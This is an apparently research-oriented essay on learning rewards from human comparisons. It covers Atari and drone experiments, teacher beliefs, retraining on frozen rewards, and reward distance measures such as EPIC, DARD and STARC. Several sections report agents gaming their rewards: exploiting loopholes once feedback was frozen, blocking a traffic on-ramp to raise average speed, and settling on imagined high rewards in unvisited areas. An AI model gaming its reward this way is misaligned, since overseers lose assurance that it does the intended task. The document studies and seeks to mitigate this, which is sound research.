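In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its tiles. Over short stretches of play, the human-trained reward model could not reliably distinguish covering one tile from covering two, but the synthetically trained model could. Over 1,000 steps, both models agreed well with the game's reward, and the agents' scores were similar. An agent that covers more tiles in a minute still collects more learned reward, even if the model scores many individual seconds wrongly. The results in Hero were much the same.

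Christiano and colleagues' agent, trained with human answers, never got past the first level of Q\*bert. The later agents succeeded with demonstrations, a different learning algorithm and more comparisons, which suggests that human answers were not the only cause of the earlier failure.

Enduro is a stranger case because the reward model predicted the teacher's answers poorly, and this is the most direct test of fit. Ibarz and colleagues compared each model's average prediction penalty with the lowest penalty possible. That minimum depends on the number of ties, because the best prediction for a tie is even odds, which has a penalty of log 2, or 0.69, while the penalty for a clear preference can be almost zero. In Beamrider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the penalty was fairly close to the minimum. In Enduro it was more than four times the minimum, the worst of the nine games.

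Enduro was the only game in which the agents beat the human demonstrator in every condition. With synthetic answers and demonstrations, they scored about 1,200, while the demonstrator averaged 641. Ibarz and colleagues explain that a faster car earns points at a higher rate, so two almost identical clips can differ by a single point, which is enough for the synthetic teacher to prefer one. The reward model missed many of these tiny differences but learned about important events such as crashes, and its output was highly correlated with the score.

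A penalty of four times the minimum may also be less bad than it sounds. If one pair in ten is a tie, the minimum is 0.07 and four times that is 0.28, while a model that gives even odds on every pair has a penalty of 0.69. A test that counts answers gives a one-point difference as much weight as a crash, so it can make a reward look poor when most of the reward's errors are about things that hardly matter.

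### When shaping helps and when it traps the agent

Ibarz and colleagues think the human teacher's advantage in Beamrider probably came from implicitly shaping the reward. In games that require a lot of exploration, the human teacher's preferences instead led to what the researchers call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. The teacher seemed to prefer clips in which the agent was exploring in particular directions. The researchers might have expected this to help, since a person can encourage promising moves long before the agent scores any points.

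The simulated bicycle that circled its starting point had a similar problem. Short comparisons make it easy to reward this kind of repetition by mistake. A clip of an explorer walking towards a door looks good every time, because the teacher cannot see that the explorer has already done it twenty times. In the 2017 guide, teachers were even told not to worry about how the agent had got into its current situation.

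Showing teachers the finished behaviour can reveal whether they were shaping or had a different goal. Someone who rewarded a car for catching up, as a step towards passing, should be disappointed if it then stays behind the next car, while an even-mode teacher would be happy with a car that never passes anyone. Ibarz and colleagues do not report asking their contractors about the finished behaviour, so they infer what the teachers wanted from the answers given during training and the behaviour that resulted.

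In more recent results, it is often unclear why the human teacher and the benchmark disagree. Luu and colleagues trained policies for seven robot datasets on human answers and on scripted ones. The average scores were close, at 75.5 with human answers and 78.6 with scripted ones, but on one walking dataset the score was 90.8 with human answers and 108.1 with scripted ones. We can't tell from the scores whether people made mistakes or preferred a way of walking that the benchmark reward rates lower.

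### A reward that its own author disagreed with

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, measured the disagreement between a person and a hand-written reward directly. Their task was to make a drone fly repeated vertical loops. The reward adds points for speed along a target circle, and subtracts points for leaving the plane of the circle and for jerky commands. The person who judged the clips was the same person who had designed the reward. They gave 1,000 usable answers:

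| | Person chose clip 1 | Person chose clip 2 | Person called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward favoured clip 1 | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Reward favoured clip 2 | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Without the ties, the two agreed on 561 pairs out of 924, or 60.7%. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time.

Merk and colleagues blame the reward. They argue that people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and visual impression, which are hard to write as a formula that scores each moment separately. The judge obviously understood the task, so inexperience does not explain the disagreement. But the experiment had only one judge and one manoeuvre, and Merk and colleagues do not report how often the judge would give the same answer twice. The clips lasted only 1.25 seconds. The software also chose many of the pairs because its reward models made conflicting predictions about them,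 so agreement might well be higher on pairs picked at random.

Some of the disagreement may also come from things the judge could not see. Merk and colleagues acknowledge that people see the shape of a flight but not quantities such as the drone's rotation rates or energy use, and that their judgement depends on the camera angle. Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalty from their robot rewards for a similar reason. A person who prefers a clip may not want the jerky commands that produced it, since the clip does not show them.

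The policy trained on human answers flew the loop in simulation and on a real 220-gram drone. Merk and colleagues let the judge pick which version to fly instead of choosing by score, because in this part of the study they assumed that no true reward was available. In their headline result, agents trained by the new method with a synthetic teacher reached 88.4% of the return of agents trained directly on the hand-written reward. This shows that the method can recover the hand-written reward fairly well, but not how well it learned what the person liked.

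How useful the hand-written reward is as a measure depends on the question. Policies from all four training set-ups flew the loop on the real drone, including one from an older method that averaged only 55.2% of the reference return, so a large difference in average return did not mean that the drone could not loop. However, that average covers three very uneven runs, and the researchers flew the version with the best score. The reward is a poor measure of which loop looks better, because its own author disagreed with it on four pairs in ten.

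### Teachers' beliefs and instructions

A teacher may also disagree with the benchmark because of what they believe about the agent. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose the reward is 10 for arriving by the cliff road, 8 for arriving by the long road, and −100 for going over the edge. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. For a driver who goes over the edge 5% of the time, its expected reward is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, which is less than 8. Two teachers who want the same thing can therefore prefer different clips, because one trusts the car to stay on the road and the other does not.

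Dandekar and colleagues put this into the formula for the teacher's choices. For each clip, they add up the advantages of the actions instead of the rewards. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what a given policy would normally do. Earlier work used the best possible policy to calculate advantages, but Dandekar and colleagues use the policy the teacher imagines the agent will follow.

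One experiment used simulated teachers to test the effect of wrong beliefs about how often an agent acts at random. The agent moved in a small grid with a goal worth 200 and cliffs worth −200. When it never acted at random, its average return was 7.92 with a teacher who knew this and 3.49 with one who thought 10% of its actions would be random. When half of its actions were random, the average was −7.36 with a teacher who knew this and −8.45 with one who thought it never acted at random. Accurate beliefs were usually best, but an agent with 10% random actions did better with a teacher who thought it had none (3.11) than with one who knew the truth (1.47).

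They then ran a study in which people compared pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. One clip in each pair showed faster driving that left less room for error, and the other showed slower, safer driving. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crashes chose the safer clips more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video, and the analysis included only answers given with extremely high confidence. Still, the study suggests that when a learned reward favors caution, this may partly reflect the teachers' doubts about the agent. If the agent drives better than they expected, it may be more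 cautious than they would want.

The wording of the question can matter too. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught all participants the same reward for a delivery game: −1 for each move, +1 for a coin and +50 for reaching the destination. In one two-move clip, the vehicle might pick up a coin but end no closer to the destination, for a total of −1. In another, it might get two squares closer, for a total of −2. The first clip has the larger total, but the second leads to a better overall result because the vehicle saves two moves later. Which clip a person should choose depends on whether they think they are judging the total within the clip or the overall result.

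Some participants were asked "Which path do you prefer?", while others were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". With nine people per group, asking about immediate outcomes moved the answers significantly towards the clip with the higher total reward. Asking about decision-making moved them slightly, but not significantly, towards the clip with less regret. Displaying the total reward or the regret beside each clip had a clearer effect, as did training people to calculate one or the other. All the participants had learned the same reward, so a person who disagrees with a synthetic teacher in such an experiment may have the same goal but be answering a different question.

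People may also change their answers when they know that a machine will learn from them. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. A rejection leaves both with nothing. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each. People who thought they were training an AI were more likely to reject unfair offers, even when this cost them money. If an experimenter used the payout as the benchmark reward, these decisions would look like mistakes, although the participants were apparently trying to teach the AI to be fair. They kept rejecting unfair offers even after the researchers told them that their decisions were no longer training anything.

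## Training a new agent on the finished reward

In most of these experiments, the score measures the original policy, which trained at the same time as the learned reward. A good score doesn't show whether the finished reward could train another policy to do the same task. One way to test this is to train a new policy on the finished reward.

The experimenter stops asking the teacher for comparisons and freezes the reward model, so it always gives the same behaviour the same number. The experimenter then trains a new policy from random weights on the frozen reward, usually with the same algorithm and settings as before, and compares its benchmark return with the original policy's. If the teacher wanted something other than the benchmark score, a person has to judge the new policy instead. Training results vary from run to run, so the test needs several new policies. Suppose the original policy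 scores 90 and five retrained policies average 30. The learned reward was good enough to train the first policy to 90, but it does not reliably train a new one to that score.

Recording the learned reward as well as the benchmark reward during retraining helps explain a low benchmark score. If the new policies collect a lot of learned reward but little benchmark reward, the problem is in the learned reward. If they collect little of either, the training may have failed. Training a policy on the benchmark reward with the same settings shows whether the algorithm can learn the task.

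### Why a new policy can fail

The original policy trains on a series of rewards rather than on the finished reward alone. Each reward is fitted to a few more comparisons than the last, and the new comparisons use clips of the policy's own recent behaviour. In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues updated the reward model with new answers from the synthetic teacher every 100,000 agent steps. If the policy found a way to collect reward without playing well, clips of that behaviour soon reached the teacher, which preferred other clips, and the next version of the reward model scored the behaviour lower.

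A new policy may explore in a different order from the original one. Suppose a robot has to get past a table to a charging point, and the original policy happened to go round the left side. All the teacher's comparisons are then about the left side. The reward network still outputs numbers for the right side, but the data doesn't determine them. If one of them happens to be very high, a new policy that starts out to the right may settle there, and the teacher is no longer providing comparisons that could correct the reward.

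The finished reward may also be a poor guide for a new agent. If most of the clips show a skilled policy, the comparisons are mainly between good behaviour and slightly better behaviour. They contain little information about which of two bad attempts is closer to success, and a policy with random weights needs that information to improve.

### Early comparisons and frozen rewards in Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tried fitting the reward only to comparisons gathered at the beginning of training. Like a retraining test, this removes the teacher's later corrections, although the reward did not come from a successful run. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. This is probably because an untrained player loses many points and wins very few, so the early clips show hardly any points being won. An endless rally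 gives a score of 0, compared with −21 for losing every point, so judged by score alone, the agent would seem halfway to playing well. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

For each of their nine Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward model, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. This is surprising because one would expect a finished reward to make a game easier to learn by giving the new agent good guidance from the start.

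In these three games, the predicted reward rose sharply during retraining while the game score collapsed. Poor training cannot explain the low scores, because the agents had become very good at collecting the learned reward by exploiting loopholes in it. The curves show only one run per game, but the average scores were also much lower.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute some of the loopholes to timing. If the learned reward model rewards aiming instead of the hit that follows, a new agent might learn to aim repeatedly without firing. During joint training, the teacher would soon see clips of this and prefer clips with hits. The score did sometimes drop temporarily during joint training while the predicted reward rose, especially when the teacher made mistakes, but they found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen.

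### Good original policies with unusable rewards

Gleave and colleagues found a larger gap with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns from an expert's demonstrations. A network learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and the policy earns reward for behaviour the network classifies as the expert's. The policy and the reward therefore develop together, as they do in learning from comparisons.

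The task was to move a point around a wall to a goal. Gleave and colleagues trained new policies on each finished reward, both in the original maze and in one where the wall had moved. The table gives benchmark returns, where numbers closer to zero are better. The figures for new policies are averages over nine runs.

| Reward | Original policy | New policy, same maze | New policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
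| Benchmark reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, based on states only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, based on states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

New policies trained on the reward based on states and actions did worse than those trained on any other reward in the table, even though that reward's original policy scored −5.05, slightly better than a policy trained on the benchmark reward itself. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the adversarial rewards are reasonable for the movements the original policy makes, but not for the different movements of a policy starting from scratch.

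The reward learned from comparisons passed the test in both mazes, so a learned reward can be good enough to train new policies. Because Gleave and colleagues list no original policy for this reward, we can't tell from this result how joint training would have affected it.

### When a better original policy comes with a worse reward

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) looks for conditions that make retraining fail. The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose benchmark reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. In every run, a synthetic teacher answered 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds, while the researchers varied how long the original policy trained between rounds. Total training ranged from 1 million steps (about 20,000 per round) to 8 million (about 160,000 per round).

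For each budget, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward. With more practice, the original policies earned higher benchmark returns, but the retrained policies earned lower ones. An experimenter who chose the budget by the original policy's score would have picked the one whose rewards were worst for training new policies.

McKinney and colleagues think the comparisons are the cause. They found that clips from an 8-million-step run were concentrated at high benchmark rewards, whereas clips from a 1-million-step run were spread much more evenly. A policy that trains for longer between rounds is bad at the task for fewer rounds, so the teacher sees fewer clips of poor performance. The reward model may then fit skilled running closely but guide a beginner poorly. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by adding clips of poor running to the data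 from the 8-million-step run.

In a 10-by-10 grid with a single goal, training the original policy for longer did not clearly harm the retrained policies, which did slightly better than the originals. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world the original policy either finds the best behaviour for each version of the reward or fails completely, so there is little room for a gradual decline.

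### Imaginary rewards in an unvisited room

McKinney and colleagues' other main experiment shows more directly how a reward can go wrong where the original policy has not been. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns benchmark reward for staying inside. The original policies mostly stayed inside, so there were few clips of the outside. The reward networks sometimes gave outside squares high values, which the paper calls "reward delusions", although nothing in the data supported them.

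The grid is small enough to calculate a nearly optimal policy for the frozen reward, so the new policies were calculated rather than trained by trial and error. An unlucky training run therefore cannot explain a bad result. Across 20 runs with a single reward network, some new policies did much better than their originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

When the reward was the average of an ensemble of five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The networks give similar values where they have data, but their errors elsewhere differ and partly cancel. Suppose staying inside is worth 10 per step, and the five networks value an unvisited outside square at 15, 2, 0, −3 and 1. A policy trained on the first network alone will stand on that square, but one trained on the ensemble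 will stay inside because the average value of the square is 3.

The ensemble hardly changed the scores of the original policies, so anyone who compared the two designs by those scores, as is usual, would have concluded that the extra networks wasted computing time.

It is unclear how widely this remedy works. McKinney and colleagues used a single network for HalfCheetah, so they do not show that an ensemble would have prevented the failures on that task. They also caution that their tasks have simple benchmark rewards, that the failures in Atari may have a different cause, and that what helps in small experiments may not help in large ones.

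### A reward that works only with its own planner

More comparisons from the outside would presumably have helped in the two-room grid. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where even unlimited data would not be enough.

Methods that infer a reward from demonstrations usually assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, perhaps with random errors. But people have systematic biases, such as overconfidence or impatience, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn how the demonstrator plans as well as the reward. Their planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and produced actions. They adjusted the planner and the rewards together until the planner's actions matched the demonstrator's.

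Many combinations of reward and planner match the observed actions equally well. Someone who walks straight to a treasure may like treasure and plan well, or may hate it and plan so badly that they always do the opposite of what they should. A planner could even ignore the reward and reproduce the observed actions, in which case any reward would fit.

To test the rewards, Shah and colleagues discarded the learned planner and gave each inferred reward to a perfect one. This is a strict form of retraining, since the new planner makes no mistakes of its own. They used simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. They also measured how often each combination of planner and reward predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved. These are the results for a demonstrator who really was optimal:

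| How the planner was obtained | Actions predicted correctly | Share of maximum benchmark return |
|---|---|---|
| Learned together with the reward | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Same, but first trained to imitate optimal agents | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact planning algorithm, not learned | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The three methods ranked in the opposite order on reward quality from their order on predicting behaviour. High prediction accuracy is difficult for all three because several actions are often equally good. In a podcast interview with Filan, Shah explained that the planner and reward learned without any preparation "together produce the right behaviour", but that the reward is basically arbitrary when optimised separately. High and low rewards were roughly balanced in these grids, so an agent trained on an arbitrary reward should earn about zero on average.

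First training the planner to imitate optimal agents largely solved the problem, because it made the explanation that the demonstrator hates treasure hard to reach from the starting point. Across all twelve simulated demonstrators, most of them biased, this version averaged 86.4% of the maximum return, compared with 2.6% without the initial training. This step assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want, an assumption that could not have come from the demonstrations.

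### Rewards that passed the test

Some later methods do better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a hand-written reward and learns a correction to it from comparisons. In its traffic task, the hand-written reward is the average speed of all vehicles, while the benchmark reward is based on commuting time. An agent can raise the average speed by blocking the on-ramp so that no other vehicles can join the motorway. The synthetic teacher compares the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers, and the correction lowers the reward for whatever the agent was exploiting.

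Citing McKinney and colleagues, the researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards for traffic, insulin dosing and pandemic lockdowns, using three random seeds. The new policies were near-optimal on all three tasks. This may be because a hand-written reward already gives sensible values in many situations the agent never visits, and the method discourages unnecessary corrections, whereas a network trained from scratch has no such starting point. The researchers did not test this explanation, and three seeds is a small number.

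They also continued training beyond the number of steps used while repairing the reward. The pandemic policy improved and the traffic policy did at least as well as before, but the insulin policy got worse with much longer training. They advise retraining for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but it means the repaired insulin reward is reliable only for a limited amount of optimisation. A user without a benchmark reward would have trouble noticing when training had passed that limit.

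*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a comparison in which the researchers froze a reward model after an early phase of training and let the policy keep learning from it. For the simulated robots, they froze it as soon as the agent stopped exploring at random. The resulting policies matched agents trained on the true objective in five of seven tasks. In a task called Absent Supervisor, the early data had not captured the true reward, and the policy exploited the error and collapsed. The policies did not restart from random weights, so this is weaker evidence than a retraining test, but it suggests that freezing a reward is not harmful in itself. The early data were sufficient in most of these tasks, though they had not been in Pong.

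### Whether the policy or the reward is the product

McKinney and colleagues accept that a failed retraining test may not matter to someone who only needs a policy that works passably in the environment where it was trained. That person can keep the policy and discard the reward. But the researchers argue that in this case the method has not learned a reward function. At most it is "preference-based policy learning", in which the reward helped during training.

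One reply is that the aim was always to train a policy. Christiano and colleagues described the agent's goal as behaving in ways the human prefers while asking as few questions as possible, which does not require a reward that works for other agents. Ibarz and colleagues labelled their frozen-reward results "contrary to our method" and took them as evidence for keeping a person involved during training. McKinney and colleagues cite the same results as a reason to doubt the learned rewards.

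These readings are compatible, because the frozen rewards had loopholes and the original policies played well despite them. What to call the method matters less than what someone plans to do after training.

If the plan is to deploy the original policy unchanged in the environment where it trained, a failed attempt to train a second agent on the finished reward does not count against that policy. A drone that has learned to fly loops does not use its reward model in flight, so its behaviour is the relevant evidence.

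The reply is weaker if training continues after the teacher has left. The original policy can then change its behaviour and find loopholes in the reward, just as a new policy can, and nobody is there to correct it. A good score when the feedback stopped is therefore evidence only about the policy at that time.

McKinney and colleagues' argument also holds for anyone who wants to reuse the reward, for example to train a different kind of network or use a better algorithm. A stronger optimiser may be more likely to find whatever errors the reward contains. They cite experiments by other researchers in which more capable agents sometimes earned more of a faulty hand-written reward and less of the true one. A successful retraining test with the old algorithm would therefore be only partly reassuring.

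A policy that was good in its original environment may be useless in a changed one. Policies trained in Gleave and colleagues' first maze run straight into the wall in the second. Someone who had kept only the policy would have to start again, but with the reward learned from comparisons they could train a new policy that reached −5.04. Either of the adversarial rewards would have left them no better off than having only the policy.

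Retraining an agent in the original environment does not show whether the learned reward will work in a new one. Michaud and colleagues studied a learned reward that closely matched the true reward in the gridworld where they had trained it. In a modified gridworld, the learned reward would have led an agent to an object that destroys the goal, giving a true return of zero. Testing whether a reward works in a changed environment requires training new policies there.

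Another option is to bring the teacher back and learn a new reward along with the new policy. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that a person can answer about 750 comparisons an hour, so their full set of 6,800 would take about nine hours. For an Atari game, that may well be less work than making a reward robust enough to reuse. Insulin dosing and pandemic policy would require expert teachers, and the researchers who repaired the rewards for those tasks considered collecting enough human answers prohibitively expensive even for their own experiments.

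## Measuring the distance between the learned reward and the benchmark reward

A retraining test takes many training runs, and a bad result can come from the training algorithm rather than the learned reward. If the benchmark reward is available as code, an experimenter can compare the two reward functions directly. Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) makes this comparison and ignores differences due to rescaling or potential shaping. Gleave and colleagues, who designed EPIC, believe it was the first method to evaluate reward functions quantitatively without training a policy.

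### How to calculate EPIC

The first step removes any shaping. For a transition in which action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the canonical form of the reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ·R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ·R(S, A, S′)]

E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently at random. The formula adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′ to the transition's reward, then subtracts the average reward for leaving s. The formula's last term is the same for every transition and only centres the result. In a shaped reward, a high potential at s lowers the transition's reward and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the potential. The potential at s′ cancels in a similar way.

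The second step compares the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution, which is a set of transitions with weights. The experimenter calculates both rewards on these transitions and takes their Pearson correlation, ρ. This is 1 if one reward is a rescaled copy of the other, perhaps with a constant added, and −1 if it is an upside-down copy. The last step turns the correlation into a distance:

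D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 and opposite rewards a distance of 1. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71, not 0.5, which is easy to forget when reading published figures.

Suppose a robot is always either on the floor or at its charging dock, and chooses at each step where to be next. The benchmark reward is 4 for every step that ends at the dock, and γ is 0.5. One learned reward is the benchmark reward shaped with a potential of 4 at the dock. A second learned reward rewards the robot for arriving at the dock but not for staying there.

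| Move | Benchmark | Shaped reward | Arrival reward | Canonical benchmark | Canonical shaped reward | Canonical arrival reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor to floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Floor to dock | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Dock to floor | 0 | −4 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Dock to dock | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |

Under the arrival reward, leaving the floor earns 2 on average, leaving the dock earns 0, and the overall average is 1. The canonical value of moving from floor to dock is therefore 4 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

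With equal weight on all four moves, the shaped reward has a distance of 0 from the benchmark. The arrival reward has a correlation of 0.45 with the benchmark and a distance of 0.53 from it. The best policy under the arrival reward keeps leaving the dock in order to come back. Comparing raw values would still have ranked the arrival reward closer to the benchmark, because it differs by a total of 4 and the shaped reward differs by 8.

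### The regret bound and its coverage condition

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much a policy can lose. If R is the benchmark reward, the regret of the best policy under the learned reward is at most

16·K·‖R‖·D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the benchmark reward and K depends on the coverage distribution. K must be large enough that, for every transition, K times its coverage probability is at least the probability that either reward's best policy makes that transition at any given time step. If the coverage distribution leaves out a transition that one of these policies makes, no K is large enough and the theorem guarantees nothing.

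An experimenter can't easily check this condition, because knowing which transitions the best policy makes would require finding that policy, which EPIC is meant to avoid. Covering every conceivable transition equally is safe when their number is finite, but it can make K enormous. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions.

The bound is also very loose. In the dock example K is 4, ‖R‖ is 2.83 if we take it as the root mean square over the four moves, and the bound is about 190. The actual regret is 2.67, because a robot that starts on the floor can earn at most 8 and one that moves back and forth earns 5.33. The theorem is useful because it shows that regret must shrink to zero as the distance does, even in an environment with different dynamics, if coverage is adequate there too.

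### Rewards that differ only on slippery ground

Gleave and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid with two reward functions, Path and Cliff. When every move succeeds, both have the same best policy, which goes along the middle row. Training on either reward would give the same behaviour, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the two rewards are equivalent.

If the agent sometimes slips, the best policies under Path and Cliff differ. Under Cliff, the agent should walk along the top row and accept a penalty of 1, because slipping off the middle row could bring a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85, and it can be computed without building a slippery grid. In the same grid, a reward given only at the goal and a shaped, rescaled version of it look quite different but have an EPIC distance of 0.

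### Distance as a predictor of return

In the maze where a point has to move around a wall, Gleave and colleagues also tested whether a reward's distance from the benchmark predicts how well new policies do. They measured each distance on transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture that switches between the two. The distances below are in thousandths, and returns closer to zero are better.

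| Reward | Random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixed coverage | Return of new policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Fitted directly to benchmark values | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Learned from comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| Adversarial, based on states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial, based on states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 |
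| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

(The benchmark's distance from itself is not exactly zero because these are estimates from samples.)

For the four learned rewards, the larger the distance, the lower the return under all three kinds of coverage. The distances also separated the good rewards from the bad ones in the maze with the moved wall, although the experimenters had measured them only in the original maze. The reward based on states and actions had distances above 0.707, which means its canonical values were negatively correlated with the benchmark's, even though the policy trained alongside it scored well.

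There are only four rewards, and none is of middling quality. Gleave and colleagues partly made up for this by measuring distance and regret repeatedly while the rewards were being fitted, and the two tracked each other closely.

On a simpler task, EPIC made 25 comparisons between rewards in 17 seconds, with fairly narrow margins of error. Gleave and colleagues estimated that training policies for the rewards would have taken over four hours.

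A simpler alternative is to correlate the total rewards of whole episodes, which reduces Ibarz and colleagues' scatter plots to a single number. This works if every episode starts and ends in the same states, since shaping then adds the same amount to every total. If the starting states vary, shaping can give the correlation almost any value. In one test, this measure gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC correctly gave approximately zero. However, it captured an effect of direction that EPIC missed in rewards for the Hopper robot. It rated running and backflipping as more similar when both were in the same direction than when they were in opposite directions, whereas EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 for all such pairs.

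### A reward built to fool the distance

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward in the table to make these measures fail. It equals the benchmark reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. An agent acting at random seldom reaches the spot, and an expert heading for the goal is even less likely to.

Under expert coverage, Mirage's distance from the benchmark was 0.05 thousandths, the same as the benchmark's distance from itself. But new policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, about as badly as those trained on the worst adversarial reward. Measuring the distance only on expert behaviour would therefore have led an experimenter to approve a reward that reliably trains failing policies.

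Under random coverage the distance was still only 17, which makes Mirage look better than any of the learned rewards. The wide 95% interval, from 3.5 to 35, was a clue that this was misleading. It was presumably wide because the estimate depended on how often the sample happened to include the mirage. On transitions from the mixed policy, which got past the wall and then strayed from the goal, Mirage's distance was 397.

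This does not make EPIC worse than running policies. Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that only checks a reward's outputs gives information only about the transitions it includes. Mirage passes because the test misses a few transitions. This is a particular problem because training draws a policy towards unusually high rewards, so the missing transitions can be the ones that the new policy ends up making.

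Poor coverage can also make a good reward look bad. In another test, Gleave and colleagues confined a randomly acting agent to a tiny square that did not include the goal. The reward fitted directly to benchmark values then had a distance of 0.705, larger than the 0.558 of the adversarial reward based on states and actions. This ranking is wrong, because the fitted reward trains nearly expert policies while the adversarial one trains policies that fail.

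### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC's canonical form averages the reward over jumps between randomly chosen states, and many of these jumps are physically impossible. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A hand-written reward may still give such a jump a sensible value, but a learned reward was never trained on anything like it, so its value there is probably arbitrary. The errors then enter the average used to canonicalize the reward of every ordinary transition.

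Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose the transitions:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ·R(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γ·R(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s in one step, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The last term still pairs states that may not follow one another, but they are close together. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC.

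To show the problem, Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that equals a shaped version of the benchmark on possible transitions and is random noise on impossible ones. In a task where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls, policies trained on this reward earned 12.2, against 9.61 for policies trained on the benchmark. DARD gave a distance of 0 between the two rewards, while EPIC gave 0.64 under random coverage. EPIC's result is defensible if the dynamics might change, because some of the noise could then matter, but it is misleading when the dynamics will stay the same, as with a robot arm whose joints will keep working the same way.

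EPIC and DARD also ranked learned rewards for a simulated reaching arm differently. With random coverage, EPIC put a reward learned from comparisons slightly closer to the benchmark (0.165) than one fitted to a shaped version of the benchmark (0.182), even though policies trained on the reward learned from comparisons averaged only 32.8, against 82.3 for the other. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, at 0.064 and 0.050, but a gap of 0.014 is too small to suggest that one reward trains policies less than half as good as the other. I would trust DARD here to rank rewards, but not to measure how much worse one of them is.

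DARD needs a model of the dynamics, although models learned from data worked about as well as exact ones in most of these tests. It also does poorly where all nearby transitions have similar rewards, as when a robot moves in tiny steps and its reward changes smoothly with distance from the goal. DARD compares each transition with its neighbours, so noise in the learned reward can dominate in these cases. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in Gleave and colleagues' maze.

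### What STARC proves

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also make the distance depend on the environment's dynamics, but their main aim is a stronger guarantee. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that ignore shaping and scale, as well as any difference that averages out over the possible results of an action. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 10 for the first state and 0 for the second gives every policy the same average return as a reward of 5 for both. STARC treats these rewards as equivalent, while EPIC can treat them as different.

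One canonical form that does this is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γ·V(S′)]

The average is over the states S′ that action a can lead to from s. V(s) is the average return from s under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. Each reward is then divided by its size, and the STARC distance is the distance between the results. In the dock example, where every move is possible and its result is certain, STARC gives the same canonical values as EPIC.

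STARC distances are zero exactly when two rewards rank every policy in the environment the same way. Skalse and colleagues also prove an upper and a lower bound. Suppose the learned reward ranks policy 2 at least as high as policy 1. The loss is the benchmark return given up by switching from policy 1 to policy 2. For some positive constants U and L,

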